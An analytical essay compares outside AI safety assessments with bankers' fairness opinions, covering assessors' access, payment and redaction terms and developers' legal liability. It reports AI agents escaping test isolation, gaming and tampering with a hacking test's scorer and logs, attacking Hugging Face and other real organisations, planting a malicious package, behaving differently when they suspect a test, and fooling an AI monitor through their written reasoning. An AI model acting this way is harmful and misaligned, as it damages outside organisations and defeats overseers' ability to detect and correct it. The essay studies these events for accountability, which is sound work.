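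Developers also hire outsiders just for skills their own staff lack, such as biologists to help design a test. This can improve the testing, but it isn't a check on the developer. Anthropic (2026) reported that a single outside partner had built all the cybersecurity exercises in which four Anthropic models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

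The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department, also test models. Neither relies on developers' fees for income, but both government bodies have depended largely on voluntary agreements for access to models before release. The US center's predecessor signed the first of these agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Government bodies can also publish their findings. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

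Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts behind outside assessments as bespoke agreements whose terms the public rarely sees. METR is the main exception, because it explains in its reports what each developer allowed it to do. It may get better terms than most assessors, since it is a nonprofit that turns down fees, and developers gain some credit for inviting it in. A commercial tester that needs fees to pay its staff might accept worse terms.

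### Payment and dependence

METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a developer for an independent assessment, but it does accept free use of the developer's models. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR estimated that it had used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits in six days. METR spent the credits on analysing OpenAI's data, so they are more like the desk a company lends its auditor than a fee. But the same work would be very expensive for an assessor that had to buy the credits.

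The usual complaint about contingent fees therefore doesn't apply to METR, but METR does need developers to invite it back. Bebchuk and Kahan thought that a bank's wish to be hired again might bias it more than the fee for any one deal. METR acknowledged a similar pressure in the OpenAI report, which few bankers have done in a fairness opinion. Its staff wrote that their work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these concerns had affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

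Commercial testers charge for their work. Brundage and colleagues want developers and funders to urgently seek ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Time, access and the right to publish

METR's recent assignments show how much the terms vary:

| Assignment | Time and access | Developer's power over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Three weeks, with the unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact, and could veto publication |
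| Frontier Risk Report on four developers, May 2026 | A one-month assessment period, with internal models and non-public evidence | Could withhold non-public evidence, but had no editorial control |
| Investigation of an OpenAI hacking incident, August 2026 | Six days on site, with about 1,300 transcripts | Could redact non-public information, and gave feedback on tone and emphasis |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
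| Study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, November 2026 | Eleven weeks at Anthropic, with internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information |

The general veto was the most worrying of these powers, because a developer that can suppress a whole report can ensure that readers see only favourable ones. Anthropic held this veto during the spring 2026 reviews, which METR described as pilots, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if a report never appeared. METR said it wanted to limit developers to redactions in future, and its later investigations have mostly worked that way. METR obtained better terms for the Frontier Risk Report (METR, 2026) by first writing a private report for each company, then asking which non-public facts it could repeat in the public one.

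A short test leaves evaluators little time to investigate unexpected results. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of "a small amount of additional evidence" from Anthropic.

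In September, METR (2026) ran a similar exercise on Claude Opus 5.5. METR stated that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies and that it did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims and conduct match what its developers intend. The summary of this work appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a new model and its tests. A reader who noticed only that METR had evaluated the model before release could easily have assumed that it had checked both compliance and alignment.

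### Seven questions about a hacking incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

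On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the other, about whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could ask which models took part, what the agents were thinking and whether they hid their actions. They could not look into whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies would work. They also could not investigate the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

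According to The Decoder, METR had argued that investigators need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff. At OpenAI, the investigators received a large set of transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

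The original plan allowed two days on site. METR pointed out gaps in the data in its first drafts, and OpenAI twice invited the team back and supplied more. The number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300, and METR substantially revised its account. The second and third visits depended on OpenAI's goodwill, but they show that an assessor can improve its access by telling a developer exactly which gaps its report will have to disclose.

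Three people couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the attackers. METR warned that these assistants made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and that its method was "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive". OpenAI also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred.

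Anthropic offered broader terms for an investigation of its own four incidents. Its agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement was useful before METR had reported anything. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic's staff came across relevant transcripts that the company's first search had missed, and through them identified the fourth incident.

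### Two reviews of a survey of sixteen people

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. To argue that the model was safe, the company had to show that the model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of its tests for this had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. METR examined this claim twice.

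The first examination was part of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared a draft of the report on February 11. METR sent its criticisms two weeks later, Anthropic revised the report, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published both versions of its review and listed the objections it had removed.

METR still had two main disagreements with the revised report. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous aims, because it thought the model might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Five of the 16 employees had at first said that replacing a junior researcher was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them.

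Private information from Anthropic eased some of METR's concerns and strengthened others. Anthropic explained several points well enough that METR withdrew or softened its objections. It also disclosed that one experiment, on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological faults and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

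METR agreed in the end that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

The second examination, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), took about seven weeks and covered the survey in much more detail. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent, the results would still have shown that nobody believed it. The survey's opening lines told employees that their answers would help decide whether the model fell into a higher risk category, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers suggested higher risk.

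METR also learned that one of those five people had never changed their answer. Anthropic thought this employee had clearly been answering a different question, and had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not directly answer. METR had repeated the company's mistake in its March review, where it wrote that all five changed their answers.

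Anthropic was expected to correct its report, so METR removed this objection from an updated review and recorded no problems there with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. The update describes the miscounted answer only in a footnote and an appendix, so someone who read only the summary could easily miss the error. METR (2026) published the original review alongside the update and recommended that people read the original. Banks do not publish their first reaction to a deal alongside the final fairness opinion, though the first reaction would often be more useful.

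METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable evidence about a widely used model, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6. METR's agreement in May is therefore little evidence of whether the company had good enough grounds in February.

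### A conclusion without most of its evidence

During its longest stay at a developer, METR tried to establish how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers speed up. The redactions make the report harder for readers to check. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

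METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. One public measure, a composite of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic removed the kind of evidence a reader would want when choosing between these figures.

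Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a company accelerates its research are valuable to competitors. But Anthropic could also give that reason to hide embarrassing evidence. Readers have to trust METR to judge whether the reason is genuine, and they have some basis for that trust because METR has the right to describe what is missing.

METR used that right to report that Anthropic's public account differed from its private one, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Privately, it put its central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". However, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested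 that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a judgment that a document serving only to protect Anthropic would not include.

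### Whether a bad result binds the developer

METR's published terms give it no power to delay or stop a release, and its reviews often come too late for such a power to be useful. Opus 4.6 was already on sale when METR began reviewing the sabotage report, and METR's opinion about Anthropic's July models appeared 16 weeks later, in November.

The reviews have mostly changed the companies' reports and the evidence they share. Anthropic rewrote parts of its reports, and OpenAI handed over more transcripts. METR's recommendations for the models themselves are not binding. In March, for example, it suggested that Anthropic monitor close to 100 percent of the activity of its coding agent, Claude Code, instead of 10 percent.

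A finding could still bind a developer indirectly if the developer had promised to act on it, but such promises have become weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. An assessor's report that a model has crossed a threshold therefore commits the developer to less than it would have under the earlier promises. The people inside a company who receive a bad finding can also often overrule it. The institute criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' consent.

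A government can force a developer to suspend a model. According to the institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security.

### What the assurance levels let a reader conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level one, a reader can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system, and must trust much of what the company supplied. At level two, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. At level three, they take even less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures. Only a level-four assessment would let a reader conclude that the company had not deceived its auditors about anything important.

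The survey of 16 employees is an example of level one. METR learned about the missing answer because Anthropic described it in correspondence. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with employees, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard. A company that wanted to hide the missing answer could have left it out of what it told METR.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They placed current practice at level one before METR spent its eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's work had some features of level two, such as staff interviews and access to internal data, but it covered one question rather than the company's risks as a whole.

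The paper's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain work if audits became common, so there is some reason to discount their enthusiasm for audits. Their low opinion of present practice is more persuasive, because several of them were assessing their own employers.

### The industry's account and an outside rating

The Frontier Model Forum concedes that few organisations can do rigorous assessments, that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare, and that reviewing documents shows how safeguards should work rather than how they actually work. It also wants assessors to have "independence of judgment", but it doesn't explain how they would keep it when the developer chooses the timing and depth of the work, and it recommends giving them "only the minimum information necessary".

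That advice protects trade secrets and model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. But following it requires knowing in advance what information is necessary. METR's understanding changed substantially after it received transcripts that OpenAI had not originally selected.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, assessed the same companies from outside. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C+ on risk assessment, the category that includes outside testing.

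No developer could edit these grades or block their publication, but that independence meant the graders saw only what companies had published or chosen to tell them. A low grade can therefore mean that a company is careless, or that it is careful but discloses little. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before METR's investigations of that summer and autumn.

The institute credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits in its safety framework, and OpenAI with strong and varied external testing. It urged Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to create ways of auditing its framework. It found that developers' frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". Even at Anthropic, much of this review is optional. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose its directors, may request an external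 review of its risk reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the Trust had not done so for the August report. METR later reviewed one section of that report.

### The terms side by side

A bank and an AI assessor differ most in what they can tell the public when they are not satisfied:

| | Fairness opinion | Outside AI safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
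| Who selects the assessor | The company's board or managers | Usually the developer, which can also decline to take part |
| Who pays | The company, often mostly if the deal closes | METR takes no fee but accepts free use of models. Governments fund their own institutes, and commercial testers charge |
| Question | Whether the price is fair from a financial point of view | Negotiated each time |
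| Information | Management's forecasts, which the bank generally does not verify | Anything from ten days with a model to weeks of interviews and internal data |
| Timing | Just before the board votes | Before release, or weeks to months after it |
| What readers see | A short favourable letter, with the bank's conflicts and often its valuation ranges | Findings and objections, less whatever the developer redacts |
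| If the assessor is not satisfied | The board usually changes or drops the deal, and no letter appears | The assessor may publish its objections, unless the developer holds a veto |
| Power to stop the decision | None | None for private assessors |

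## Does the comparison with fairness opinions hold for AI?

The comparison partly holds. AI developers already control their assessors in many of the same ways that companies control their banks, and the standards for judging a model are at least as loose as those for judging a price. But so far, developers get little legal benefit from passing an assessment.

The argument that outside assessments will turn into procedural cover has four premises:

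1. An assessment protects the developer, and a careless one protects it as well as a careful one.
2. The developer chooses the assessor, pays for the work and decides what it covers.
3. The standard is loose enough for an honest assessor to reach a favourable answer.
4. Mistakes rarely come to light soon enough to cost the assessor any business.

If all four are true, lenient assessors will gradually win most of the work, even if no assessor lowers its standards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers start with a strict assessor, which reports unfavourably 30 percent of the time, and half start with a lenient one, which does so 2 percent of the time. Developers keep an assessor after a favourable report and pick a replacement at random after an unfavourable one. Lenient assessors would have about 75 percent of the work after five rounds and 86 percent after ten, before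 levelling off near 94 percent. But if they lost another 13 percent of their clients each round because their mistakes were exposed, their share would level off at about 67 percent.

### What a pass is worth today

AI developers have little protection comparable to Delaware's rule for directors who rely on experts, although legislators have begun to create some. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, notes that Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which certification would help companies in court but not shield them entirely.

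An assessment can also protect a developer politically. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep a pledge worded that way even if its evaluator were careless.

Anthropic stated in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, "do not reduce our accountability". But whether a careless assessment gives a developer legal protection will depend mostly on future court rulings and legislation.

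### Choosing and paying the assessor

Developers choose most of their private assessors and pay many of them. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that no other organisation has a larger deployment of Anthropic's coding agent. When it announced the appointment, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. The fee may matter less than the rest of Accenture's business. The firm helps companies and governments adopt AI, so it has a reason to want them to trust the models.

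A month later Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR, which takes no fees, meets that test more easily than most. But Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is still too close to the company. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI developers, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR disclosed both facts itself. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. This seems the more serious problem, because METR could not solve it by keeping more distance from developers' employees.

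In the autumn, Anthropic still had the right to block a whole outside review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it could have blocked their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced its broader access, and they expected different terms in future.

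Government institutes are a partial exception to this premise, since developers do not fund them.

### How much room the standard leaves

A bank valuing a company has an established formula and usually a market price to check its answer against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the OpenAI hacking incident, thinks developers' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

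When Anthropic chose between two versions of Claude Mythos 5, an outside assessor could have defended approving either one, given the test results available at the time. Anthropic had trained one version with extra exercises meant to teach it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. After the model had broken into real systems, Anthropic concluded that leaving out the exercises had been a mistake.

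Assessors working to a loose standard can reach a favourable answer, but they don't have to. If METR had relied on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the company about the risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Narrow factual questions also leave less room for leniency than an overall judgment of risk. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR's investigation corrected an earlier belief that only one or two agents had directly attacked Hugging Face.

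### When mistakes come to light

Mistakes about AI models sometimes surface within months, but often by luck. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test. METR (2026) reviewed the risks of the released model in March and counted weeks of public use without a major incident as reassuring evidence.

Anthropic discovered the January break-in only in August. It had started searching its old test records in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. The absence of known incidents was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared in March, though the discovery doesn't refute METR's conclusion, which was about catastrophe and a finished model with more safeguards.

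This premise therefore holds only in part. Hundreds of thousands of people may use a new model within days, and they will find its common faults. Their experience reveals much less about a rare catastrophe, where a mistaken approval would matter most.

### Why some AI assessments deserve more trust

Many assessors of AI models are nonprofits or government bodies, and several have published findings unwelcome to the developer, such as METR's objections to Anthropic's evidence. Banks almost never publish such disagreements with their clients.

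The lack of a legal reward also encourages careful assessments. A developer that invites METR in today gains information and some credibility, but the credibility lasts only while readers believe that METR does careful work, so the developer has a reason to prefer a careful assessor. If a statute gave every approved assessor's favourable report the same legal effect, the developer would lose much of that reason.

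This evidence comes from a small group, however. Developers that invite critical outsiders are probably more confident in their practices than those that refuse.

### Why an AI assessment can be weaker evidence

A fairness opinion can be checked against the company's share price and sometimes against a rival bidder's higher offer. There is no market price for the danger that an AI model creates for other people. A developer's share price doesn't adequately reflect that danger, because investors care about its profits and can lose no more than they invested.

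Most of the people at risk are also outsiders. Stockholders can usually vote on a merger or sell their shares. Hugging Face had no vote on whether OpenAI should test the hacking skills of thousands of agents. Underwriters Laboratories certifies consumer products and is paid by their manufacturers. Weil argues that this works because the people who buy a product are usually those it might hurt, so manufacturers benefit from rigorous tests. An AI model can attack a company that has never dealt with the model's developer, and the developer's customers may hardly care.

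Money can compensate the stockholders of a company sold too cheaply, but it may not repair the damage from an AI catastrophe. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that an AI disaster could cost at least as much. A developer with, say, $500 billion in assets could pay about 3 percent of $16 trillion. Liability for the rest would not make it more careful, because it could not pay. Legal protection is therefore worth less to a developer in the worst cases than in cases of serious harm that it could afford to pay for.

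AI models and their uses also keep changing after the assessor leaves. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that in less than a year OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT and then added the ability to interpret and create images. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model to pursue plans with many steps, although people had assumed that models which only produced text could not carry out long projects. An assessor could have tested the model thoroughly and still missed this use, because nobody had yet written the program.

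### Models that recognise a test

AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, whereas a company's factories don't perform better because a banker is valuing them. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo Research's account of its preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence either way. Apollo would have needed substantial further experiments to learn more.

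Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 5 percent of realistic situations. If it treated 100 independent tests as real, its chance of passing them all would be 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6 percent. But if it recognised 90 of the tests and behaved well in those, only the other ten could reveal the misbehaviour, and its chance of passing all 100 would rise to about 60 percent.

The problem persists in the newest models. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests could show. It also reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that misbehaviour would be harder to detect from the model's reasoning and actions.

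A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and measured how often its models did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Because it was all simulated, the results do not show how often these models would do the same harm in the real world.

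The record of Mythos 5's real attack was also hard to interpret. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, largely accepted that the model believed this and called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Anthropic then re-ran parts of the record with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. By September, Anthropic had decided that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

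Assessors who use AI to read long records face a version of this problem. When Anthropic gave one of its AI monitors the record of the Mythos 5 attack, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. After Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

### Harm before any release

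A merger can't harm stockholders until it closes, so a bank that gives its opinion beforehand has at least reviewed the deal before it can do harm. The AI incidents of 2026, by contrast, happened while developers and their partners were still testing models.

METR found that OpenAI's agents, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which by then had contacted the FBI.

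OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. An assessor whose job was to review models before release would have had no reason to look at it.

The break-ins by Claude models were similar in this respect. In one exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations it knew about in July, and neither had noticed the break-in.

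In these cases the testing itself created the danger. Testers often run models without the usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The models in Anthropic's tests had internet access by mistake, but according to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access before the institute's own incident. More outside testing could therefore cause more incidents unless assessors contain the models as carefully as developers should.

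Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that a model could misbehave this seriously. It has since added tests based on the incidents. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an earlier alignment evaluation that could block the model's use inside the company as well as its release. An outside assessment would have to start just as early to cover the same risk.

### Is a weak assessment better than none?

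Developers can reply that even a limited review will find something, and this is often true. METR had only six days at OpenAI, but its review greatly changed the public account of what had happened. Preparing for METR's investigation led Anthropic to discover the January break-in.

A weak assessment can do harm if its favourable report makes other people less watchful. Suppose regulators, journalists and customers would together catch 40 percent of a developer's serious faults without an assessment, and an assessor catches 10 percent. If the others then relax slightly and catch 36 percent of the remaining faults, the total rises to about 42 percent. If they relax much more and catch only 20 percent, the total falls to 28 percent. In this example, the assessment does more harm than good if the others catch less than about 33 percent of the remaining faults.

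Nobody has measured how much AI assessments reassure people who read about them. The Federal Trade Commission's long inaction while it received Facebook's favourable privacy reports suggests that the effect can be large. Gyges fears that AI assessments could have a similar effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a government, whereas Anthropic can dismiss METR.

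The risk of false reassurance depends heavily on how the assessor reports. METR lists what it could not examine and what the developer removed, which gives readers little reason to feel reassured too easily. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can spot those who are too friendly to the companies they assess. A weak assessment is probably better than none if it is reported this way, but it may well be worse than none if the public is told only that experts reviewed the model, particularly if a regulator then stops investigating.

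### Wanting protection and taking care

People can also want legal protection and still take care. A surgeon may keep thorough notes both to inform the next doctor and to prepare for a possible lawsuit, and the notes are just as useful to the patient whatever the motive. A developer's lawyers may likewise insist on a demanding assessor because a thorough report will stand up better to hostile questions in court.

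This is a good reply to anyone who treats a developer's interest in protection as proof of bad faith, but it assumes that someone will ask the hostile questions. If a court or regulator only checks that an assessment took place, the lawyers have no reason to pay for a thorough one and may have reason to avoid it, since its findings could help injured people sue.

How a developer handles damaging information is therefore better evidence of care than why it hired an assessor. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search from about 141,000 test records to 481 million. It also published the record of Mythos 5's attack and admitted that choosing that version of the model was a mistake. These disclosures may have helped its reputation, but they could also help someone suing the company, so a wish for legal cover does not explain them well.

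A rule that rewarded only the certificate would discourage such openness. Weil argues that a liability shield replaces a developer's incentive to reduce risk in any worthwhile way with an incentive to do only what earns the shield. Under such a rule, a developer that already had its certificate would gain no further legal protection by searching another 481 million records, and might find something it would have to disclose.

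## Can an outside assessment shield an AI developer or its directors from liability?

A favourable outside assessment can help an AI developer in court, but under most of the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 it would not decide the case. How much it helps depends on who is suing. People harmed by a model sue the company and usually have to show that the company was careless. Stockholders who sue the directors generally have to show something close to bad faith, and any money they win normally goes to the company rather than to the victims.

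### When injured people sue the company

Most claims by injured people would be for negligence. The injured person has to prove that the company had a duty to protect people like them, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this caused the harm. Reasonable care is the care a sensible company would have taken in the same position, so a developer can't defend itself by showing that it sincerely thought its model was safe.

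In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand gave a rough test of reasonable care. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $20 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that does without it is negligent under this test. Real juries never get figures this neat, but for a report to be useful in court, an assessor would still have to examine which precautions were available and how much harm they would have prevented, rather than only rate the overall risk "very low".

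An assessment can still help a developer show that it looked for dangers and fixed those it found. It helps less if the developer mainly argues that its rivals commission the same kind of review. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

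Assessments can also hurt a developer in court. Suppose a developer rejected advice like METR's suggestion that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its coding agent's activity, and an agent then did serious damage while unmonitored. The victim's lawyers would present the advice to the jury as evidence that the developer knew of the danger, even if they could not prove the rest of the assessment correct. In many US states, a jury that finds a conscious disregard for other people's safety can add punitive damages.

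A warning can also help the victim prove causation. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. That argument is weaker if an assessor had described the same kind of attack a few months earlier.

A favourable report also has to arrive in time. METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came too late to show that Anthropic had good grounds for releasing the model.

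A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if an outside assessment shows that the manufacturer was careful. The European Union has extended this rule to software in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Individuals, but not companies, can claim under the directive for injuries and some kinds of property damage. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. An outside assessment might still help a developer argue that its product had no defect.

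### When stockholders sue the directors

In Delaware, directors who study an outside assessment before approving a model's release can claim the same protection, under the same conditions, as directors who rely on a fairness opinion. But a merger needs the board's approval, while executives may release a model without asking the directors. If they do, the directors have made no decision that requires this protection.

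When the board does decide a question, the assessment has to cover that question. For example, a director who cited METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5 as proof that the model was aligned would be relying on advice METR never gave.

Most large Delaware companies have charter clauses that protect directors from damages for careless decisions. For directors of an AI developer, the greater danger is a claim that they failed to monitor the company. The duty to monitor comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information about whether the company is obeying the law. Directors breach the duty if they don't try, or if they have a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. Courts treat either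 failure as bad faith, which charter clauses cannot excuse.

The judge in *Caremark* thought a claim that directors had failed to oversee their company might be the hardest in corporate law to win, and for two decades stockholders almost always lost. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how they could succeed. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and a listeria outbreak in its products killed three people in 2015. According to the complaint, managers had been receiving worrying test results for years, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report such results.

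The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, government inspections of its factories, and occasional outside audits. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the case go ahead, reasoning that these measures showed that managers had been dealing with food safety, but not that the directors had made any effort to monitor it themselves. The case later settled for $60 million.

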